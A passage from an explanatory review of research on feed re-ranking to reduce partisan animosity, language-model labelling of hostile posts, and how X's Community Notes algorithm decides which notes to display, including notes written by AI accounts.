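They then gave the same rules to GPT-4, using 205 posts to improve the instructions and keeping the other 200 for the final test. Testing on separate posts matters because instructions adjusted to fit particular posts may work worse on new ones. On the 200 test posts, GPT-4's totals differed from the human totals by an average of 1.2 points, with an alpha of 0.78. The two sets of totals also ranked the posts similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order.

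GPT-4 did much worse on two rare qualities. Alpha was −0.09, slightly worse than chance, for support for undemocratic practices, such as rejecting an election result. It was 0.32 for support for undemocratic candidates, even though GPT-4 gave the same rating as the humans on 97.5% of posts. The humans had given 99% of the posts a 1 on both qualities, so a program that always answered 1 would have matched them more often than GPT-4 did, without detecting any support for either. These errors had little effect on the totals, but a platform couldn't have relied on these ratings to find calls to reject an election.

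Newer models may do better, but agreement with two researchers would not show that the public shares the researchers' judgement, or that Democrats and Republicans would label the posts the same way.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether the labels were good enough to change feelings. They showed 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans different versions of a mock feed of 60 political posts, or no feed, and measured their coldness towards the other party on a feeling thermometer.

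| Feed, using the human labels where needed | Animosity compared with the engagement-based feed (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Posts with high totals demoted | −5.0 |
| Posts with high totals replaced | −4.5 |
| Posts with high totals behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Chronological | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

This experiment links human ratings of posts to lower animosity, but only in comparison with an engagement-based feed. Animosity was just as low with the chronological feed, which used no raters. The posts were all political, people read them for about seven minutes, and the researchers measured feelings straight afterwards. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices.

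How the platform handled labelled posts also mattered. People who saw warnings over posts were much more likely to feel that the platform threatened free speech than people whose feeds demoted or replaced such posts. The warnings did less to reduce animosity among Republicans than among Democrats.

In a later experiment with 558 people, Jia and colleagues compared demoting posts based on human labels with demoting them based on GPT-4's labels. Average animosity was 69.0 with the human labels and 69.3 with GPT-4's, compared with 74.8 for the engagement-based feed. Replacing the human raters made almost no difference, at least in this short test on a mock feed.

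### Where the judgements go wrong

Reviewers are often too slow to inform ranking. The German law gave platforms 24 hours to act on a report, but posts are most prominent in people's feeds when they are new. A language model can work fast enough. Piccardi and colleagues' system sent each user's feed to a server for scoring and re-ranking, which added about three seconds when the user first opened the feed.

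Raters' political bias is harder to fix with faster software. Of the seven *Annotator in the Loop* raters who answered a survey about themselves, six described themselves as liberal and the other preferred not to say. All seven lived in or around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. One said it was "very difficult to remain unbiased" about far-right politics. The researchers had asked raters to adopt each comment author's point of view, which may have helped. They recommend recruiting people with more varied views in future.

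A high agreement score doesn't rule out a bias that all the raters share. If liberal raters saw conservative anger as moral outrage and liberal anger as reasoning, they would agree with one another, and a classifier trained on their labels would demote conservatives in everyone's feed. A language model that matched those labels in a test could have the same bias. A platform could check for this by having raters from both parties label the same posts and comparing their answers.

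Raters also miss sarcasm and allusions, especially when they see a comment without the conversation around it. The American raters struggled with Canadian politics. The researchers limited this problem in later batches by leaving out comments that mentioned Canada or Trudeau, but a platform with users in Canada can't do that.

Countries and languages that aren't a company's priority may have to wait longer for evaluators. YouTube's first evaluators for borderline videos were in the United States. It extended the programme to other English-speaking countries, then to places such as Brazil, France and Germany, and took until March 2021 to reach all its markets. Labels can also go out of date when a company changes its rules. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* recounts how Meta relaxed its rules in early 2025 to allow more derogatory language. Some decisions made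 under the old rules would then no longer have been correct examples for a classifier.

The work can also hurt the people who do it. One of the raters in *Annotator in the Loop* found it at times "disillusioning and demoralizing", though another reported no major or lasting effect. Toxic comments reduced the hours raters were willing to work. Mixing in kinder comments and letting raters choose their own hours helped. YouTube says better automated detection has reduced the amount of harmful material its reviewers see.

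## Field tests of re-ranked feeds

Jia and colleagues tested their labels only on a mock feed. Two later experiments re-ranked people's real feeds. One demoted or added hostile posts on X for a week, and the other tested five algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit over several months.

### How an extension reorders a feed

Neither experiment needed a platform's permission. Participants installed a browser extension, a small program that can change a web page before the user sees it. In the X experiment, it worked as follows:

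1. The user opens the "For You" feed, and X sends a batch of 35 posts, five of them advertisements.
2. The extension intercepts the batch and sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server.
3. A small, fast classifier picks out the political posts.
4. A language model scores the political posts for hostility.
5. The server changes the order and returns the batch, which the page displays in the usual way.

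X showed its loading symbol while posts were sent out for re-ranking. The control group's posts were also sent out but came back in their original order, so the delay can't explain any difference between the groups.

The method works only in a desktop browser, not in the phone apps where most people use social media. It also gives researchers access only to posts the platform has already selected for the user. To add other posts, researchers have to collect them in advance.

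### What counted as hostile

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used this method on 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Science published the final version in November 2025. The researchers took their definition of hostile content from Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu, in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, a survey experiment with 32,059 people. It measured eight attitudes that could threaten democracy:

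- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for violence against the other side
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
- doubting facts because they favour the other party

The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, one for each attitude. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues cite the earlier test by Jia and colleagues as evidence that a model can make these judgements, but that test used GPT-4, a stronger and slower model.

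Posts that met the threshold of four mostly expressed contempt. Dislike, distrust, avoidance and doubting facts tended to appear together, so a post could qualify without mentioning democracy or violence. A post urging violence against opponents might fit only three categories (dislike, support for violence and support for undemocratic practices) and so not qualify.

Before the re-ranking began, about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile. These hostile posts made up 10.6% of all the posts participants saw, or about 17 a day. Most X users probably see fewer, because the researchers excluded people with little politics in their feeds.

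The extension multiplied each hostile post's position by its score and then by 10, and moved the post down that many places. A post in third place with a score of 4 dropped 120 places, and one with a score of 8 dropped 240. People could still reach these posts by scrolling, but few would scroll that far.

### A week with fewer hostile posts, or more

Piccardi and colleagues ran two parallel experiments in July and August 2024. Participants first used X as usual for three days. Over the next seven days, the extension demoted hostile posts for about half the participants in one experiment and added them for about half in the other. The rest kept their normal feeds. The added posts came from the feeds of other participants with the same politics.

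The researchers asked how people felt about the other party's supporters the day after the experiment ended. They also put questions in the feed during the week, as yellow posts with a slider. The table shows the differences from the control groups on scales of 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Hostile posts demoted (727 people) | Hostile posts added (529 people) |
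|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, next day | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Either next-day result alone would be weak evidence, since the true change could be anywhere from close to zero to above four degrees. Together they are much stronger evidence, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance of getting two results at least this strong would be about 1 in 3,000. The researchers did not correct their main outcomes for multiple tests. A strict correction for the four tests of warmth would leave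 the in-feed results significant but not the next-day ones.

Demotion had a larger effect on the in-feed answers than on the next-day survey because the in-feed answers include people's immediate reactions to a particular post. The control group saw the question just after a hostile post, while the other group saw it where the hostile post would have been. The next-day survey is therefore a better guide to lasting change.

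The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the next-day survey, in which people reported how often they had felt various emotions on social media over the past week. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that these effects were probably short-lived. The survey also used a coarser scale and relied on memory, so small changes may not have shown up. Neither experiment affected how calm or excited people felt.

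The two changes had effects of similar size even though one altered the feed far more. Demotion removed about 15 of the 17 hostile posts people would have seen each day, while the other experiment added only about four. The added posts came from the 100 with the highest hostility scores, so each one may have had a stronger effect. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the true effects could differ several-fold.

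Besides warmth, the researchers surveyed participants on the seven other attitudes in their definition, including support for violence and for undemocratic practices. None of the seven changed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and a model's predictions of which group people were in, based on their comments, were little better than chance. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, citing concerns about censorship.

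### Engagement on X

The researchers found no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked, reposted, replied or posted. Demoting hostile posts might still reduce how much people use a platform. People whose feeds demoted hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in the control group, and the study was too small to tell whether this 10% difference was due to chance. The researchers also paid participants, told them to use X every day and sent daily reminders, which would hide any tendency to use X less.

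People liked hostile posts slightly less often than other political posts (4.6% of those they saw, compared with 5.2%) and reposted both kinds at nearly the same rate. Political posts as a whole received more likes and reposts than non-political ones. An algorithm optimised only for likes and reposts might therefore promote political posts in general rather than hostile ones in particular. These figures exclude replies, which X's formula weighted far more heavily than likes.

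### Five algorithms on three platforms

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking algorithms. They published the results in March 2026. Three of the five came from a contest with $60,000 in prize money, according to the challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The team chose the other two, which use Jigsaw's Perspective classifiers.

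- "Uprank Bridging" reorders posts and comments by the average of six scores: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" uses the same average but subtracts points for hostile and manipulative language.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defy expectations about Democrats and Republicans. One example the team gave its language model was Texas producing more solar energy than California.
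- "Diverse Approval" replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both the average Democrat and the average Republican to find valuable, interesting and engaging. It applies the idea of bridging without asking any actual Democrats or Republicans.
- "Add News" inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics. It matches them to the user's interests and keeps them to at most 15% of the feed.

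The second algorithm scores each post by this formula:

score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of the six bridging scores. P averages the scores for fearmongering, stereotyping, and a mix of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T averages the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

Suppose an eloquent attack on the other party has B = 0.5, P = 0.6 and T = 0.2, while a plain, friendly post has B = 0.3, P = 0.1 and T = 0.1. The first algorithm ranks posts only by B, which measures how constructive the writing is, so it can put a well-argued attack first. The second subtracts half of P and half of T from B. The attack then scores 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the friendly post scores 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.2, so the friendly post comes first.

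These two algorithms moved the average item by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The other three mostly replaced or added posts and kept the rest in the same order.

Each participant either had their feeds on all three platforms re-ranked by one algorithm or, in the control group, kept the platforms' normal rankings. Each algorithm had between 1,300 and 1,450 users, and the control group had about 2,700. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The two Jigsaw-based algorithms started in early September and the other three in early October, or on 21 October on Facebook. The final survey was in mid-January, after three to four months of re-ranking.

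### Effects on polarisation

Together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.003 to 0.051. The measure includes the feeling thermometers and questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The table shows each algorithm's effect on polarisation and on an index of how good people's recent experiences on the platforms had been. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

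| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five | −0.027* | −0.038* |

"Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" were the only two algorithms with significant effects on polarisation. The differences between algorithms are well within the margin of error, so this doesn't establish that these two work better than the others. The comparison between the two Jigsaw-based algorithms suggests, though not conclusively, that demoting outrage matters as well as promoting constructive posts.

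Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, finds it most striking that all five estimates point the same way, and infers that most alternatives to the platforms' algorithms would be an improvement. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five groups were compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarised by chance, every algorithm would appear to reduce polarisation.

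On the feeling thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. The paper's abstract reports this figure, but it isn't significant at the 5% level, and the confidence interval runs from a narrowing of about 3 points to almost no change. About half the change seems to have come from people warming to the other side (0.025 SD) and half from cooling towards their own (0.028 SD), though neither is significant alone. A feed with fewer attacks on opponents might make people less proud of their own party.

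Five other outcomes didn't detectably change: well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, and knowledge of the news. Even "Add News" didn't improve knowledge. Trust in people generally, which Stray and colleagues had registered as a secondary outcome, rose by 0.06 SD. Answers to questions in the feed showed no effect on warmth towards the other party or negative emotions, but few people responded.

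### Time and enjoyment

Stray and colleagues report that people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X. These figures probably describe mainly the two Jigsaw-based algorithms rather than all five, since they match the supplement's estimates for those two to within 0.001 minutes on every platform. The likely cause is that the statistical model compares people at the same stage of the experiment on the same date. The control group's assigned start date coincides mostly with the start of those two algorithms, which began a month before the others.

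A simple average of the five separate estimates gives smaller changes:

| Platform | Published figure for all five (minutes a day) | Simple average of the five | Range across algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 | −0.29 | −0.46 to +0.06 |
| X | +0.32 | +0.13 | −0.51 to +0.48 |
| Reddit | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.22 to +0.01 |

Four of the five algorithms increased time on X, while "Diverse Approval" reduced it by half a minute. These changes are small in minutes, but not as a share of the little time people spent on the sites on their computers. Average daily use was about 5.6 minutes on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the published changes amount to 7% less time on Facebook, 11% more on X and 11% less on Reddit.

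The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team writes in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it doesn't know why X differed from the other two platforms. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief. Whatever the reason, the result for X gives some support to the team's claim that a platform's existing algorithm isn't always the best at keeping people on the platform.

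The decline in people's reported experience could also matter to a company. The index covered meaningful connections, useful information, upsetting experiences and content that seemed bad for the world. It fell most for "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes". Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be unpleasant, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced ones people valued. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" looks like the better choice, since it reduced polarisation about as much as "Add News" with no significant decline in reported experience.

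### Weak points of the Challenge

The main statistical problem is the number of outcomes. The public preregistration, Beknazar-Yuzbashev's *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), lists ten main ones. The effects on three of these, polarisation, experience and time on the platforms, were significant. The supplement reports no correction for multiple tests. If none of the ten had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of three or more significant results would be about 1%, so luck is unlikely to explain all three.

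But the result for polarisation is the weakest of the three. Its p-value is about 0.02, and a strict correction for ten tests would require 0.005. The effects on experience and on time spent on X would pass. Such a correction is arguably too harsh, because four of the five algorithms were designed specifically to reduce polarisation and the team had registered the pooled test in advance. If so, the result is moderate evidence, but it needs replication.

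The study was also small for the effects it found. The team had expected about 1,500 people per algorithm to be enough to detect changes of 0.1 SD. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones made the estimates more precise than expected, but an effect still had to be about 0.034 SD or larger for the pooled test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The effect it found was smaller, so its estimate may be too high.

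Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the researchers analysed 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. The algorithms couldn't have driven away the people who dropped out, because the extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first two weeks. This makes the loss less of a problem for the comparison between groups. The loss does make the sample less typical, as does the recruitment. The team screened more than 250,000 people to find participants, and 62% of the final sample leaned Democratic.

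The later loss of participants is more worrying. The survey before the election had 5,700 responses and the final one only 3,739, when the team had hoped for up to 12,000. People with new algorithms were no more likely to stop answering than the control group, and the main result barely changed when the researchers included people who had kept the extension for only two days. These checks make serious bias less likely, but different kinds of people may still have left each group.

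Restricting the experiment to computers probably made the effect smaller. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, so some still saw the platforms' normal rankings for most of their browsing. Participants in the X experiment had much more exposure to re-ranking, averaging 44 minutes a day on the re-ranked site. This may be one reason a week of re-ranking there had at least as much effect as months of it in the Challenge.

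X may also account for much of the Challenge's effect. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the experiment, polarisation fell by only 0.015 SD, which isn't statistically significant. That estimate is too imprecise to show that re-ranking fails on Facebook and Reddit, but the evidence that it works there is weak.

Jigsaw helped to pay for the experiment, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The preregistration limits how much a funder could influence the analysis, and only one of the two Jigsaw-based algorithms had a significant effect. "Add News", which came from the contest, did slightly better than both. The funding is therefore a reason for an independent replication, but the weak statistical evidence is a more serious problem.

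### Warmth towards opponents and the gap between parties

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point result with 2.1 points in the X experiment and 0.96 points in Levy's test of news subscriptions, and suggest the field may be producing replicable results. But the X experiment measured only warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge and Levy measured the gap between people's ratings of the two parties.

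If about half of the Challenge's 1.5 points came from warming to opponents, then about 0.7 points would be comparable with the 2.1 points. This estimate is rough because the split comes from an index that also includes the questions about friends. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the results don't contradict each other, but their shared direction is stronger evidence of replication than their similar size.

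### Compared with one-off treatments

Re-ranking a feed reduces animosity between parties less than many short exercises do, at least at first. In *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found that they reduced animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. In the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, 23 of 25 treatments reduced animosity, the best by 10.5 points. The most successful introduced people to sympathetic individuals from the other party or emphasised an identity that the two sides share.

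The effects of such treatments soon fade. Holliday and colleagues found that the average effect disappeared within two weeks. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman had Democrats and Republicans talk to each other about their perfect day. The conversations initially reversed about two decades' worth of polarisation, but the effect was gone within three months.

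| Test | Measure | Change | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts demoted on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | Warmth towards the other party | 2.1 points warmer | The day after a week of re-ranking |
| Five algorithms (Stray and colleagues) | Gap between the parties | 1.5 points narrower (not significant alone) | During three to four months of re-ranking |
| News from the other side (Levy) | Gap between the parties | 0.96 points narrower for those who subscribed (not significant alone) | About two months after the offer |
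| 77 one-off treatments (Holliday and colleagues) | Animosity | 5.4 points lower on average | Gone within two weeks |

A platform could re-rank feeds indefinitely, whereas most people will never do an exercise in understanding their opponents, let alone repeat it. Stray and colleagues therefore regard the effect of re-ranking as sustainable, and they write in their summary of the results that it might even compound.

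There is little evidence that depolarising effects compound. Holliday and colleagues found no evidence that giving several treatments in one sitting, or repeating them as "booster shots", produced larger or more durable effects. Changing a feed may work differently, by removing something that keeps provoking people. But the Challenge's main estimate combines the surveys before the election and before the inauguration, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded between them. Neither field experiment tested people's feelings months after the re-ranking stopped.

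Holliday and colleagues conclude that lasting change will probably require altering how politicians behave and the incentives that reward conflict. Stray and colleagues count a new platform algorithm as such a change in incentives, though their experiment couldn't test this. Olson (2025) writes in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* that genuine dialogue remains the most effective tool but is hard to scale.

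Some members of the Challenge team are now building software for Bluesky that will let people use similar feeds outside an experiment. This could show whether anyone keeps such a feed by choice. It will be less useful for measuring effects on polarisation, because people who choose a calmer feed may already differ from those who don't.

### Who judged the posts

People set the criteria in both experiments, but nobody judged the individual posts in participants' feeds. Piccardi and colleagues chose the eight attitudes and the threshold of four, and a language model judged the posts against them. In the Challenge, human raters had labelled the comments used to train Jigsaw's classifiers, and outside experts had assessed the reliability of the news outlets. For "Challenging Stereotypes", team members labelled posts by hand to decide how strict its quality filters should be. The team didn't systematically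 check the language model that predicted approval for "Diverse Approval", so inaccurate predictions may explain its weak result as much as any flaw in the idea.

The criteria are politically sensitive. In the X experiment, 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds counted as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. The difference might reflect what people were posting, the researchers' definitions or errors by the model. For example, the researchers told the model to count challenges to the legitimacy of election results as an undemocratic practice. Voelkel and colleagues note that nearly 300 candidates who denied or questioned the 2020 result won Republican nominations in 2022, so even an accurate model could find more such posts in Republicans' feeds. The researchers didn't detect a difference in how demotion affected the two parties' supporters, but Republicans could still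 object that a platform using these criteria would demote a larger share of the political posts in their feeds.

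## Review by volunteer crowds

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, lets volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, a rule meant to stop either political side from controlling which notes appear. The programme began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch.

### From a misleading post to a displayed note

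New contributors can only rate other people's notes. They earn the right to write their own by giving ratings that match the eventual verdicts, and lose credit for ratings that don't, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). A note usually reaches the public as follows:

1. Users ask for a note on a post. If enough of them ask, X alerts contributors with a good record. Contributors can also choose posts themselves.
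2. A contributor writes a note explaining why the post may be misleading, nearly always with a link to a source.
3. Other contributors rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful".
4. An algorithm uses the ratings to score the note, and updates the scores every hour.
5. If the note passes, X holds it back briefly and then displays it under the post for everyone. The decision can change until two weeks after the contributor wrote the note.

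Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025. They found that 1% of the contributors allowed to write notes had written 31% of the total.

### How the model finds agreement

The algorithm counts a "Helpful" rating as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. It then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings in this formula:

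predicted rating = β0 + βn + βr + θn × θr

β0 is contributors' general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and βr is how lenient a particular rater is. The two θs place the note and the rater on the main divide among contributors, with one side positive and the other negative. When note and rater are on the same side, θn × θr is positive and raises the predicted rating. βn is the appeal that remains once the formula has accounted for everything else, so it measures how helpful people find the note whichever side they are on.

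Suppose β0 is 0.2 and βr is 0 for every rater. Note A appeals strongly to one side, with βn = 0.1 and θn = 0.8. Note B appeals to both, with βn = 0.5 and θn = 0.1. Of 100 raters, 95 have a θr of +0.7 and 5 have −0.7.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating from the 95 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Predicted rating from the 5 | −0.26 | 0.63 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Average if the sides were equal | 0.30 | 0.70 |

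The formula can give predictions below 0, which mean a firm "Not Helpful". A plain average would favour Note A because its supporters outnumber its opponents, but the algorithm favours Note B because it has the higher βn.

X's model learns the positions from ratings alone, with no information about anyone's politics, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the positions closely match party politics. In the United States, 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 95% of those on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. The model captured the main political divide in all 13 countries the researchers examined. In Japan and Brazil, that divide reflected attitudes to elites as well as left and right.

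### The threshold for display

Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that the main model requires a βn of at least 0.40 and a θn between −0.5 and 0.5. Note B meets both conditions and Note A meets neither. Notes must also meet other requirements, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Since November 2025, a second model has also been able to approve notes with fewer ratings, so the 0.40 threshold no longer determines every approval.

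A note also needs enough ratings. The main model pulls βn towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings showing no appeal. If a note's real ratings point to a βn of 0.5, the model's estimate reaches 0.40 only after 36 of them. This stops a handful of enthusiasts from getting a note displayed, but it also holds back good notes that few people look at. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undisplayed notes that had met every other requirement of the main model. A third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

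Laprevotte proposes displaying a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X has already displayed. The comparison covers support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a test on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had displayed. X sometimes asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, and 86% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 91% for the notes X had displayed.

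The proposal also changes how easily people can manipulate the system. In Laprevotte's simulations, a single established account could block 24% of the notes it targeted under X's rules and only 6% with the new rule added. But five accounts working together could get 18% of their target notes displayed with the new rule, compared with 4% under X's rules.

### Why divisive posts go without notes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 12% of the notes that called a post misleading were shown to the public. Contributors agreed that another 3% were unhelpful. The remaining 85% never got a verdict, because they had too few ratings or too little agreement between the sides. The display rate has changed little since. X displayed 11% of the 857,256 notes that Laprevotte studied from November 2025 to August 2026.

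Election notes did worse than notes in general:

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| Britain, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, which people on both sides want to stop.

The formula explains the difference. Suppose a note accurately corrects a false claim about an election. Raters on one side, at +0.7, give it an average rating of 0.9, while raters at −0.7, whose side is spreading the claim, give it an average of 0.2. If the two sides are equal in number and β0 is again 0.2, the values that fit these ratings are βn = 0.35 and θn = 0.5. The note just misses both conditions, and the model cannot determine from the ratings that it is accurate.

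The note doesn't need the approval of most opponents, because it would meet both conditions if the hostile side's average rose to 0.3. But even that much support is hard to get when people rate by party. Among posts with proposed notes, a note was displayed on fewer than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign and 3% of those by Elon Musk.

Contributors may write worse notes during an election campaign, when they want to score points against the other side, so the low rate for elections doesn't prove that X is hiding thousands of accurate corrections. But X does fail to display some accurate notes. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. X never displayed the note for 74% of these posts.

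X could lower the threshold for displaying notes, but then it would display more notes that one side considers unfair. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, calls this a paradox of consensus. People trust the notes partly because X displays so few on controversial subjects.

### Delay and spread

The notes that X displays are usually accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and other studies in which notes mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers.

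Notes often arrive too late. In early 2025, half of the displayed notes passed the algorithm's test more than 15 hours after the post was published. The wait for ratings typically took less than five of those hours, so much of the delay came before anyone had written the note. Average delays are longer because some notes take days, and the Oversight Board cites estimates of 26 and 66 hours.

Studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62%. But a note typically appears after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If a post would otherwise get 100 reshares, and the note affects only the last 20, it prevents roughly 9 to 12 of them. This delay may explain why another study in Laprevotte's review found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation as Twitter introduced the programme.

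Notes may also lead authors to take posts down. By the time Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected their data, 33% of posts with displayed notes had disappeared, compared with 15% of posts whose proposed notes had not been displayed.

The delay matters most when events move quickly. The think tank Demos found that users could see hardly any notes during the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024, so the programme did little to counter the false claims that fuelled the violence, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

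### Whose posts get notes

In the United States, right-leaning accounts receive more displayed notes than left-leaning ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated users' politics from the members of parliament or Congress they followed. Right-leaning accounts wrote 58% of the American posts with proposed notes. X displayed a note on 12.9% of these posts, compared with 8.3% of the posts with proposed notes by left-leaning accounts. About two-thirds of the posts with displayed notes therefore came from right-leaning accounts.

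The researchers warn against reading this as proof that X flags the right more often, because they could examine only posts that were still online. Left-leaning users may be more likely to delete a post once it has a note. But deletion rates would have to differ greatly between left and right to explain the whole gap. If Americans delete a third of such posts, as users do worldwide, people on the left would have to delete about half of theirs and people on the right only a fifth.

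Even if the gap is real, the data can't show whether it comes from bias in the system or from right-leaning accounts posting more claims that people on both sides recognised as misleading. The second explanation is possible because the bridging rule makes it hard for left-leaning raters to get a note displayed without some support from the right.

The sources a note cites and its author's politics can also affect whether X displays it. Notes that cited professional fact-checkers were more likely than average to appear, particularly when the author's ratings placed them on the right. X displayed 27% of such notes by authors on the right, compared with 18% of those by authors on the left. Conservatives are more likely than liberals to distrust fact-checkers, so a conservative who cites one may be correcting their own side, or choosing cases that are hard to dispute.

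### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI programs have written a growing share of the notes on X, but people still rate them. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined the first seven months, in which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of the notes that people wrote.

The comparison slightly favours the AI accounts because they can only write notes that call a post misleading, whereas 18% of human notes argue that a post is not misleading, and X never displays these. Even if none of those human notes counted as a success, the success rate for the rest would be only about 10.8%.

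The difference was larger for political notes. X displayed 15.8% of those written by AI and 5.7% of those written by people. Raters were less likely to call rejected AI notes argumentative or biased than rejected human ones. AI could therefore help with the divisive posts that Community Notes handles worst, although X still didn't display most of AI's political notes. The AI accounts also chose which posts to write about, so they may have picked easier ones. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give people and AI the same posts.

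R Street also reports a "verdict success rate" of 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for people. This rate counts only notes that received a final verdict, so it leaves out those that had too few ratings or that split the two sides. It is therefore a poor guide to how AI would do on divisive subjects.

Raters characteristically faulted AI notes for being unnecessary. They gave this reason in half of their "Not Helpful" ratings of AI notes, and some AI accounts had corrected jokes as if they were serious claims. Concentration is also a risk, since these 24 AI accounts wrote 14% of the notes that X displayed, and the public mostly doesn't know who runs them.

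R Street, which favours limited government, uses the results to argue against European-style regulation of platforms and for a federal law that would override some state laws on AI. The display rates come from X's public data, so other researchers can check them, but they provide little evidence on whether regulation would work better. R Street also suggests using AI to rate notes, giving its ratings less weight than those of humans. That would speed up verdicts, but agreement between the two sides would then come partly from a model's predictions of each side's views.

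### Meta's and TikTok's versions

Meta built its own Community Notes on X's published algorithm and uses them in the United States instead of professional fact-checkers. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a public description updated in September 2026, the programme covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta is starting tests in 16 Latin American countries, but won't display notes there until it is confident the system works.

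On Meta's platforms, a note doesn't affect how widely a post can spread, whereas a fact-checker's rating of "false" could lead Meta to demote it. As a partial remedy for late notes, Meta notifies some of the people who had already reshared the post, commented on it or asked for a note.

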